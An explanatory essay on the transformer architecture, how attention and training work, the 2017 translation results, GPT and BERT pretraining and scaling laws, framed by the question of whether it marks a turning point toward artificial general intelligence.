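# The transformer and the race toward artificial general intelligence: is this a technological turning point?

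## Background: language models, general AI and three meanings of "turning point"

The transformer is a design for neural networks, the kind of computer program behind most of today's artificial intelligence. Eight researchers at Google published it in June 2017 in a paper on machine translation titled "Attention Is All You Need". Nearly all leading AI systems now use it in some form, including the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies and states are competing to extend those systems into artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Many people call this a turning point, but they mean different things by the term, and whether they are right depends a good deal on which meaning they intend.

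### How a language model works

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. Its units, called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells, are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and passes a simple function of the total to the next layer. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them or more. Programmers write a training procedure that sets the parameters, and the useful behaviour comes from the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces.

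Training finds the parameter values by gradient descent. The parameters start out random. A program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer and computes a single number, the loss, which is larger the worse the output was. Calculus then gives, for each parameter *w*, the rate at which the loss *L* would rise if that parameter rose slightly, and the program moves the parameter a small step the other way:

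*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The backpropagation algorithm calculates all the rates of change in one backward pass through the layers, which makes the method practical even with billions of parameters. One step changes very little, so developers repeat it on fresh batches of examples until the loss has nearly stopped falling or the budget runs out.

A language model applies this to text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able"). The model takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6 on that token.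 At a probability of 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and at 0.9 it is about 0.1.

Next-token prediction doesn't require anyone to label data, because the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text. Developers can therefore train models on text from across the internet. The task can be difficult. For example, to give a high probability to the last line of a worked sum it has not seen before, a model needs some internal process that does the sum. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The transformer is one way of arranging the layers in a neural network. Its distinguishing feature is attention, an operation in which each position in the text takes a weighted average of information from other positions.

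Developers train a leading model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. It produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no particular tendency to give helpful answers. A base model continues the text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

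Further training turns the model into a usable product. Developers usually train it first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning, in which its outputs are scored and its parameters adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The scores can come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Automatic checks have helped to produce "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without the intermediate steps answered "a sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line, then settled on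 the coffee bean. Developers call a model an agent when they also give it tools, such as a web browser and a place to store notes, and let it pursue a goal over many steps.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). As a rule of thumb, pretraining a transformer takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training run recorded by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's use of computing power, was for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or some eighty times as much. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, in its November 2026 version, estimates that training compute for frontier language models (the most capable at a given date) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which means it has doubled every 5.2 months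 and increased roughly 10,000-fold in all. This estimate excludes the computing power used to answer queries, which is a growing share of the total because reasoning models use more of it per query.

### A working definition of AGI

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularized it among computer scientists. A workable definition is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled humans. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) calls a similar level "Competent AGI", which it defines as performance at or above the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks.

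The definition compares a system with people who have the skill in question, so a model's English prose is judged only against that of fluent, literate adults. It excludes physical work but includes the ability to learn new skills. A system can be superhuman at one task and still be far from general, as chess programs have been for decades. The definition concerns what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it, so software able to do an accountant's job would qualify even in a country that banned firms from using it. Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of September 2023 one level lower, at "Emerging AGI", because those systems reached the median on some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but fell short on most.

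The word "most" leaves room for argument, and there is no agreed list of tasks. There are also rival definitions, and Aguilera Briones (2026) shows in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that whether a given system counts as AGI can depend on which one is used.

Even if that were settled, it would still be unclear whether AI marks a turning point. A very capable system changes little if hardly anyone deploys it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, also argue that AI could have very large effects on society without ever reaching human-level abilities. They prefer to classify AI by its effects, and their classification is a good place to start in defining "turning point".

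### Three senses of "turning point"

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone sort technological changes by how broad and how extreme they are. At every level, they require the change to be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. A change can mainly affect one domain, as nuclear weapons affected warfare. It can reach most of the important parts of life, as electricity did. Or it can be as extreme as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which altered the long-run course of human welfare. If machine learning is treated as the single domain, the scheme yields three separate claims one could make about the transformer and what has followed from it.

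**A turning point in the field** is a change in how researchers do machine learning. One can test for it by comparing laboratories in 2016 and 2026 on which network design researchers start from, whether those working on translation and images share methods, and how many chips a group needs to take part. A design that won some translation contests but left the rest of the field unchanged would not count. Even if practice did change after 2017, the main cause could have been cheaper and more plentiful computing power rather than the transformer.

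**A turning point in the economy** is a change comparable in size and speed to electricity or the computer. Both are general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Speed complicates the comparison with AI, because the earlier technologies were slow to raise productivity. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam, electricity and information technology all had big effects on productivity, but only after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites Crafts's work on steam, which dates the gains to after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Steam-powered industries were at first too small to have much effect on productivity across the economy, and the full benefit came only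 after firms had gathered their workers into factories. Computers raised productivity sooner, but the economist Robert Solow still complained that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

So weak productivity figures in the first decade are poor evidence either way about a turning point in the economy, since a technology with no great future would produce them too. It is more informative to look at whether ordinary firms are adopting the technology and reorganizing their work around it.

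**A turning point in history** is a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution or larger, marked by a lasting break in growth or in who does the thinking. On growth, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot world output and war-making capacity over some four thousand years on a logarithmic scale, and both lines bend sharply upward at the Industrial Revolution. They judge that neither electricity nor the internal combustion engine alone produced such an extreme change. They find no clear case of a single technology that did, because the largest breaks seem to have come from clusters of technologies interacting with other social changes. They add that AI may be unusual in being one underlying method that gives rise to a whole cluster.

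The second half of the test has no real precedent, since earlier machines left the inventing and deciding to people. It could also be met without unusually fast growth. Kishtainy reports that the economist William Nordhaus devised tests for whether an economy is approaching unbounded productivity growth and found most of the conditions far from met. Much of the economy is physical, and people still have to cut hair and look after toddlers. Machines could therefore conceivably do most of the world's research while growth stays within familiar limits, which would be a break in history on the second half of the test but not the first.

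A turning point can also be hard to recognize as it happens. Crafts argues that the essence of the First Industrial Revolution was a new method of invention rather than rapid short-run productivity growth. A careful observer in 1800 who looked only at growth would have missed it.

Comparisons with the Industrial Revolution also need some care because writers use them to make claims of different sizes. Kishtainy counts steam, electricity and computing as three separate industrial revolutions and thinks AI may well bring a fourth. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, uses the Industrial Revolution as a parallel for a general-purpose technology that raises productivity and reorganises labour. Both claims are about the economy. Holden Karnofsky made the larger claim, about history, when he defined "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable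 to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

A technology can be a turning point in one sense and not in another. Nuclear weapons were plainly a turning point within their own domain, because they changed the calculation behind any war between great powers and nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build them. They were not one for the economy. Economists do not generally count either the weapons or nuclear power as a general-purpose technology, and most industries carried on much as they would have without them. Nuclear weapons also did not produce a lasting break in growth or shift thinking from people to machines, so they do not meet the test for history either. But someone who believes that the power to destroy civilisation is epochal in itself will say that history turned in 1945, and Makrehchi compares AI with nuclear technology on similar grounds, as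 a source of irreversible and global harms. Electricity was clearly a turning point for the economy but, by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's reckoning, not for history.

### The years since 2017, and three views of them

The period is short. In 2017 the Google team trained the larger of its translation models in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. Transformer language models followed within a year or so, including OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a version of GPT-3.5, and its unexpected popularity set off the present boom. Systems of that time could not reliably pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine or write working software from a simple request. Bengio and colleagues report that the leading systems did both by early 2026. OpenAI's first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Since then the best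 score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In late 2026 the industry's largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips, each far faster than any of the eight used in 2017.

There are three broad, competing views of these years. The first is that AI is a break in history. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) argues that if AI comes to replace human labour in most domains, its closest analogues are the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. The second view is that AI is a normal technology, perhaps as important as electricity, whose effects will arrive gradually because firms and institutions take a long time to change. The third is that the idea of a turning point is mistaken or overstated. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*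 (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, denies that the evidence shows a new phase of human history, while *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) objects to making AGI the goal.

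## How a transformer works

### The difficulty with recurrent networks

Before 2017 most of the leading translation programs were recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a sentence one token at a time and carries forward a memory, which is a vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length. At each position *t* it combines the vector for the current token, *x*ₜ, with the memory from the step before, *h*ₜ₋₁:

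*h*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁)

This makes training slow, because step 50 cannot start until step 49 has finished. Graphics chips get their speed from doing thousands of calculations at once, and a chain of dependent steps leaves much of that capacity idle. Developers can process several sentences side by side, but memory limits how many, especially when the sentences are long.

The chain also makes it hard to connect distant words. In *Transformer*, a blog post about the new design, Uszkoreit (2017) gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", where a recurrent network can connect "bank" with "river" only by carrying information through every word in between. In training, the correction must travel back along the same chain, and it tends to shrink on the way. If each step preserved nine-tenths of it, only about half a per cent would remain after fifty steps. The LSTM, the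 best-known recurrent design, reduces this shrinkage but still works step by step.

Long sentences posed a further problem for translation. Early neural translators used one recurrent network, the encoder, to compress the source sentence into a single vector, and a second, the decoder, to produce the translation from that vector. The vector was the same size for a sentence of fifty words as for a sentence of five. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) gives an example of the errors this could cause. The test sentence said that a doctor may admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The translation began well but ended with the French for "depending on his state of health".

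Their remedy was to keep a separate vector for every source word. Before producing each word of the translation, the decoder calculates a weight for every source vector and takes the weighted average, a process they called attention. The version they trained on sentences of up to fifty words maintained its quality even on longer sentences, while the older design's quality fell steeply with length.

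At this stage, attention was an addition to a recurrent network, and both the encoder and the decoder still worked step by step. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrence and kept the attention. Their design relies on self-attention, which processes each position in a text using information from other positions in the same text. Self-attention was already in use, but they knew of no earlier translator, or similar model that turns one sequence into another, built from it without recurrent or convolutional layers.

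### Tokens and positions

The transformer used in current language models is the easiest version to follow and consists of about half of the original translation system. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe it in detail in *Speech and Language Processing*.

The program first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector from a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The smaller of the two main 2017 models used vectors of 512 numbers. Training sets the numbers in the table. After training, "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about money, and the later layers adjust the vector to fit its context.

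Self-attention on its own takes no account of word order. Without some further information, each word in "dog bites man" would end up with the same vector as in "man bites dog". The program therefore adds a second vector to each embedding to mark its position. The 2017 models used waves of different lengths for this:

PE(*pos*, 2*i*) = sin(*pos* / 10000^(2*i*/*d*))

PE(*pos*, 2*i*+1) = cos(*pos* / 10000^(2*i*/*d*))

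Here *pos* is the position, *d* is the length of the vector and *i* numbers the pairs of entries in it. The shortest wave repeats about every 6 positions and the longest about every 63,000, so together the waves give each position its own pattern. Vaswani and colleagues hoped these waves would make relative distances easy to learn. They also tried a version that learned a vector for each position during training, and the results were nearly identical.

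### Attention, step by step

At every position, an attention layer multiplies the token's vector by three matrices of parameters. This gives three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value, each with 64 numbers in the 2017 models. The query represents the position when it is being updated. The key represents it as a possible source of information for other positions, and the value is what it contributes to them.

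To update one position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with every key, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. It divides each dot product by √*d*ₖ, where *d*ₖ is the number of entries in a key, to get a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The output is the weighted average of the values.

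With the queries, keys and values of all the positions stacked as the rows of three matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the whole operation is

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

The product *QK*ᵀ has a row for each query and a column for each key, so a single matrix multiplication produces every score. Softmax works on each row separately.

Suppose a text has three tokens with the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the query of the third token is (1, 1). The dot products are 1, 1 and 2. Since *d*ₖ is 2, the layer divides them by 1.41, which gives 0.71, 0.71 and 1.41. Raising *e* to these powers gives 2.03, 2.03 and 4.11, which total 8.17, so the weights are about 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. If the three values are (8, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 6), the output is

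0.25 × (8, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4) + 0.50 × (2, 6) = (3, 4)

Half of the result comes from the third token, because its key has the largest dot product with the query. In a trained translator, the matrices would ideally give "river" a key that has a large dot product with the query of "bank".

Dividing by √*d*ₖ keeps the scores from growing with the number of entries in the vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, each product of two entries also has mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product adds up *d*ₖ of these products, so its variance is *d*ₖ and its typical size is √*d*ₖ, which is 8 for a key of 64 numbers. Two scores that lie 8 apart produce weights of about 0.9997 and 0.0003, so the layer's output is almost a copy of one value. Such a layer is also hard to train. A weight α changes with its own score at a rate of α(1 − α), which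 is about 0.0003 here, so gradient descent barely changes the scores. Dividing by 8 reduces the gap to 1, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and a rate of about 0.2.

Vaswani and colleagues only suspected this. In earlier experiments with large keys, plain dot products had done worse than the older method, which computed scores with a small neural network. The team wanted to keep the dot product because chips can compute it very quickly as matrix multiplication.

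A language model also needs a mask, because the whole text is available during training and the model could otherwise copy the next token instead of predicting it. The program sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. If the query (1, 1) in the example had belonged to the second token, the mask would have removed the third, leaving weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and an output of (4, 2).

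Because of the mask, a transformer can learn from every position in a text at once. One pass over 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 predictions, none of which depends on a later token. A recurrent network makes the same predictions one after another. A transformer has this advantage during training and when processing a prompt, but it still generates text one token at a time.

Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, because a single average can blur together information that should stay separate. Each head has its own three matrices. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix. The smaller 2017 model had eight heads with vectors of 64 numbers, and since 8 × 64 = 512, they took about as much computation as one full-size head. "Attention Is All You Need" reports that a model with one head translated noticeably worse than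 a model with eight, and that a model with thirty-two was also slightly worse.

Different heads seem to pick up different relationships. Uszkoreit describes a pair of English sentences in which "it" refers to an animal in one and a street in the other. A French translation needs to distinguish them because the two nouns differ in gender. In one head of a trained model, most of the attention weight at "it" fell on "animal" in the first sentence and on "street" in the second, and the model translated both correctly. Attention weights are only a partial guide to how a model reaches its output, since a large weight does not always have a large effect.

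### The rest of the layer

After attention comes a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately:

FFN(*x*) = max(0, *xW*₁ + *b*₁) *W*₂ + *b*₂

In the smaller 2017 model, the feed-forward network expands each vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces negative numbers with zero, and shrinks the result back to 512. Replacing the negatives is essential because the two matrix multiplications that expand and shrink the vector would otherwise be equivalent to a single one. Every position in a layer uses the same parameters, but each layer has its own.

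The title "Attention Is All You Need" exaggerates somewhat, since each encoder layer in the paper's model has about 1 million weights in its attention matrices and about 2 million in its feed-forward network. But attention is the only part that moves information between positions, and the title's point was that the model could do this without recurrent layers.

Two further devices, residual connections and layer normalisation, make it practical to train many layers. A residual connection adds the output of each part of a layer to that part's input instead of replacing the input. Jurafsky and Martin describe this as a stream that runs up through the model at each position, which attention and the feed-forward network each add to in turn. Residual connections also give the corrections in training a direct route back to the early layers. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries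 from each entry, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. This keeps the numbers in a range where gradient descent works well.

The 2017 models normalised after each addition. Most current ones normalise before attention and before the feed-forward network, which works better. If *X* holds the vectors that enter a layer, one row per token, the layer now computes

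*A* = *X* + MultiHead(Norm(*X*))

*H* = *A* + FFN(Norm(*A*))

The result *H* has the same shape as *X*, so developers can stack as many layers as their computing budget allows. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The original translation system had two stacks of six layers each, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processed the source sentence without a mask, since the whole sentence was known in advance. The decoder had a mask, and each of its layers had an extra attention step that took its queries from the translation so far and its keys and values from the encoder. Bahdanau and colleagues had originally invented attention to do the job of this extra step. GPT-type language models have no separate source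 sentence, so they keep only the decoder and drop the extra step.

### Comparison with recurrent and convolutional layers

Vaswani and colleagues justified the design by comparing self-attention, recurrent and convolutional layers. Convolutional layers, which combine each position with a fixed number of neighbours, were the main alternative to recurrence at the time. In the table, *n* is the number of tokens, *d* the length of each vector and *k* the number of positions that a convolution covers. O(·) describes how a quantity grows, ignoring constant factors.

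| Layer | Work per layer | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | O(*n*²·*d*) | O(1) | O(1) |
| Recurrent | O(*n*·*d*²) | O(*n*) | O(*n*) |
| Convolutional | O(*k*·*n*·*d*²) | O(1) | O(log*ₖ* *n*) |

For a sentence of 50 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, *n*²·*d* is about 1.3 million and *n*·*d*² about 13 million, so self-attention needs roughly a tenth of the work of a recurrent layer. Self-attention needs more work than a recurrent layer once a text has more tokens than the vectors have entries. The self-attention figure also understates the transformer's work, because it leaves out the feed-forward network and the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, whose work grows as *n*·*d*², like a recurrent layer's. A full transformer layer therefore saves little arithmetic, if any. Its advantage over a recurrent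 layer is that chips can do the arithmetic for all the positions at the same time.

Convolutional layers share that advantage but differ from self-attention in the last column. With *k* = 3, information needs about seven convolutional layers to cross a text of 1,000 tokens if the convolutions are spaced out for the purpose, and hundreds if they are ordinary. It needs about 1,000 steps in a recurrent network and one in self-attention. Vaswani and colleagues relied on earlier research for the idea that shorter paths make long-range relationships easier to learn. They did not run an experiment that changed only the path length.

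### The cost of long texts

Because attention connects every position with every other, the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs of positions, and one of 100,000 tokens has ten billion. Each head in each layer has to process these pairs, except for the nearly half that the mask rules out.

Transformers also need a lot of memory to generate long texts. The program stores the keys and values of all the earlier tokens so that it does not have to calculate them again. In the plain form of attention, this takes two vectors per token in every layer. A model with 96 layers and vectors of 10,000 numbers would store nearly 2 million numbers for each token. At two bytes per number, a text of 100,000 tokens would take up almost 400 gigabytes. A recurrent network uses the same amount of memory however long the text is, because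 it compresses the earlier tokens. However, it cannot recover details it discarded along the way, whereas a transformer keeps a separate record of every token.

To address the first drawback, Vaswani and colleagues suggested restricting attention to a neighbourhood of *r* positions, which would cut the computation to O(*r*·*n*·*d*) but lengthen the longest path to O(*n*/*r*). Later designs have reduced both drawbacks.

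### The 2017 experiments

The main tests used a standard collection of about 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and a larger English–French one of 36 million. Quality was measured by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that compares a program's output with a human translation. BLEU calculates the proportion of words in the output that also occur in the human version, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. If the human translation is "the cat is on the mat" and the program produces "the cat sat on the mat", five of the six words match and three of the five pairs. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four proportions, calculated over the whole test set, and lowers the score if the output is too short. A good translation that uses different words scores badly, so even skilled human translators score well below 100. For scale, attention raised the score of Bahdanau and colleagues'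 recurrent translator from 17.82 to 26.75 on English–French.

The larger transformer scored 28.4 on English–German after three and a half days of training, which took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The best earlier recurrent result was 26.30, from an ensemble (several models whose predictions are combined) that took 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, nearly eight times as much. An ensemble of convolutional models had scored slightly higher, at 26.36.

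Ensembles take a lot of extra compute to gain a point or two, so comparisons between single models are more informative about the design. The single-model version of that recurrent system scored 24.6 with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the same training compute as the larger transformer. The best earlier single model scored 26.03 with slightly less. The larger transformer therefore led by between two and four points at roughly equal training compute. The smaller transformer scored 27.3 after twelve hours of training, with about a seventh of the larger one's compute.

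The compute figures are rough. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the training time by the number of chips and an estimate of each chip's speed, for their own models and other people's. An error of 20 or 30 per cent would not matter much when comparing 1.8 × 10²⁰ with 2.3 × 10¹⁹.

BLEU scores from different papers are also harder to compare than they look. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored the same translations under several common settings, which differ in, for example, how they separate punctuation from words. The results varied by as much as 1.8 points for one language pair and by 0.8 for English into German. Post could not establish which settings the 2017 paper had used, or even whether its scores were case-sensitive. Two versions of the English–German test set were also in use. These differences could account for much of the transformer's two-point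 lead over the ensembles, but probably not all of it, and they don't explain the saving in compute.

The English–French results were more mixed. The smaller transformer scored 38.1, below several earlier single models. The larger one scored 41.8 in the paper's abstract and results table, but 41.0 in its text. The best earlier ensemble scored 41.29, so the claim to have beaten every previous system on this pair holds only if 41.8 is the correct figure.

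Besides translation, the paper tested the transformer only on parsing, which means dividing a sentence into its nested phrases. The results were modest evidence that the design could do more than translate. Researchers had built specialised parsing programs over decades. A four-layer transformer with little adjustment for the task scored 91.3 out of 100 when trained on about 40,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, while the best comparable parser scored 91.7. With some 17 million further sentences, the transformer scored 92.7, higher than earlier systems trained that way, though two systems that used other methods had scored 93.0 and 93.3.

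Vaswani and colleagues tested somewhat larger models and found them better, as they had expected. The largest had 213 million parameters, and they made no prediction about models with a thousand times as many. They did not train a model on general text to answer questions or write essays, and they said nothing about artificial general intelligence. They planned to try attention on images, audio and video, to restrict it to nearby positions when inputs were very long, and to generate output less sequentially.

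## How transformers came to dominate machine learning

The transformer introduced in 2017 was a translation program. By 2021, researchers were using versions of it to answer exam questions, classify photographs and predict the shapes of proteins. The transformer spread first because of a new training method, and then because models trained that way kept improving as developers made them larger.

### Pretraining on unlabelled text

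Before 2018, researchers usually designed a separate network for each language task, such as answering questions about a passage or judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each network on thousands of examples that people had labelled by hand, which was expensive, even though unlabelled text was plentiful.

In 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it, continuing to train all its parameters on labelled examples for each task. To avoid designing a new network each time, they wrote every task as a single sequence of text. For a multiple-choice question, they combined the passage and question with each possible answer in turn, and the model scored each combination. The model, now known as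 GPT-1, beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. On RACE, a set of reading questions from school exams, it got 59.0 per cent right, compared with 53.3 per cent for the previous best, an ensemble of nine models.

The team also tested which component mattered most. The full system averaged 74.7 points over eight tasks, compared with 59.9 for the same transformer without pretraining and 69.1 for a pretrained LSTM. Pretraining therefore added about 15 points, and using a transformer instead of an LSTM added about 6. The second figure may overstate the transformer's advantage, since the LSTM had only one layer.

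Google responded in October 2018 with *BERT*, in which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) removed the mask that hides later tokens, so that each position could draw on the words on both sides. This ruled out next-token prediction, so they picked 15 per cent of the tokens at random, hid most of them and trained the model to restore the originals. BERT set new records on eleven tasks. On GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, it scored 80.5 to GPT-1's 72.8. A smaller BERT the same size as GPT-1 also beat it comfortably, so size was not the only reason. However, BERT was also trained on more text, because its data included the English Wikipedia.

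BERT was also easy to reuse. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on a single cloud processor, and Google released the code and the trained models, so a small laboratory could adapt a model that it could never have afforded to train. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes what followed as a "gold rush" towards ever larger language models.

### From fine-tuning to prompts

Fine-tuning still required labelled examples for every task, but OpenAI's next two models reduced that need. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1, and was trained on 8 million web pages. The idea was that web text already contains examples of many tasks, such as French sentences followed by English translations. GPT-2 scored 63.2 per cent on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, without any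 training on that test. The previous record was 59.2 per cent. GPT-2 was much weaker at recalling facts, and correctly answered only 4 per cent of the questions in a test called Natural Questions.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, with 175 billion parameters. A user could show it a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. Given "cheese: fromage, bread: pain, apple:", a model of this kind continues with "pomme". Its parameters do not change, and the examples affect the output only because attention lets each new token draw on the earlier text. On the TriviaQA quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3 per cent with no examples, 68.0 with one and 71.2 with several. The last score matched or beat that of every fine-tuned model that also had to answer without looking up documents. Brown and colleagues trained models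 of eight sizes and found that examples generally helped the larger ones more.

On the high-school part of RACE, GPT-3 scored 46.8 per cent, while GPT-1, with less than a thousandth of the parameters, had scored 57.4 after fine-tuning. GPT-3's advantage was that a single model could attempt almost any task expressed in words, without a new dataset or another round of training.

### Scaling laws

Brown and colleagues had a specific reason to expect that a much larger model would be better. Some of them had just worked on Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a study of how a transformer's loss depends on its size, its data and its training compute. That team trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss *L* followed simple formulas:

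*L*(*N*) = (*N*_c / *N*)^0.076

*L*(*D*) = (*D*_c / *D*)^0.095

*L*(*C*) = (*C*_c / *C*)^0.050

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *C* the training compute, while *N*_c, *D*_c and *C*_c are fitted constants. Each formula applies when the other quantities are not limiting performance. Each is a power law, so doubling *N*, *D* or *C* always multiplies the loss by its own constant factor. For parameters the factor is 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, so each doubling cuts the loss by about 5 per cent.

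With *N*_c at 8.8 × 10¹³, the first formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model of GPT-2's size and 1.60 for one of GPT-3's, if both have enough data. This means that the smaller model typically assigns a probability of about 10 per cent to the correct next token, and the larger one about 20 per cent.

The network's exact shape mattered surprisingly little. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The choice between a transformer and an LSTM mattered more. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens, which had more preceding text to draw on.

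The rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token also comes from Kaplan and colleagues. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2*N* operations. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many. That makes 6*N* for each token, and so

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

A developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model: with ten times the compute, it would be about five and a half times larger but trained on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters) and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia were all trained on about 300 billion tokens.

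The advice was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the mistake to the learning rate, which developers normally lower during training and which works best if it reaches its minimum just as the data runs out. The earlier team had used one schedule for every run and measured performance partway through, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Many of its models were also very small, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

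One of the newer team's three methods fits the formula

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

The constant *E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, since no one can predict text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data. Minimising the sum while holding 6*ND* fixed gives

*N* ∝ *C*^(β/(α+β)) and *D* ∝ *C*^(α/(α+β))

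If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so with a hundred times more compute, the model should be ten times larger and trained on ten times more data. The fitted exponents were 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for data. The other two methods gave almost exactly one half for each, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73 for size and 0.27 for data.

To test the result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives

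6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

which is close to the 5.76 × 10²³ they counted for Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but did better on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent to Gopher's 60.0. Human forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4 by June 2023, more than a year later. This is a single comparison at large scale, as the team acknowledged, but it is a fairly clean one because the two models had nearly the same design and cost.

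Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and this ratio became a common guideline. Developers soon went far beyond it. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 70B, which was the same size as Chinchilla, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Chinchilla. The guideline minimizes the cost of training a model of a given quality but doesn't account for the cost of running it. A company that expects billions of queries can save money overall by training a smaller model for longer.

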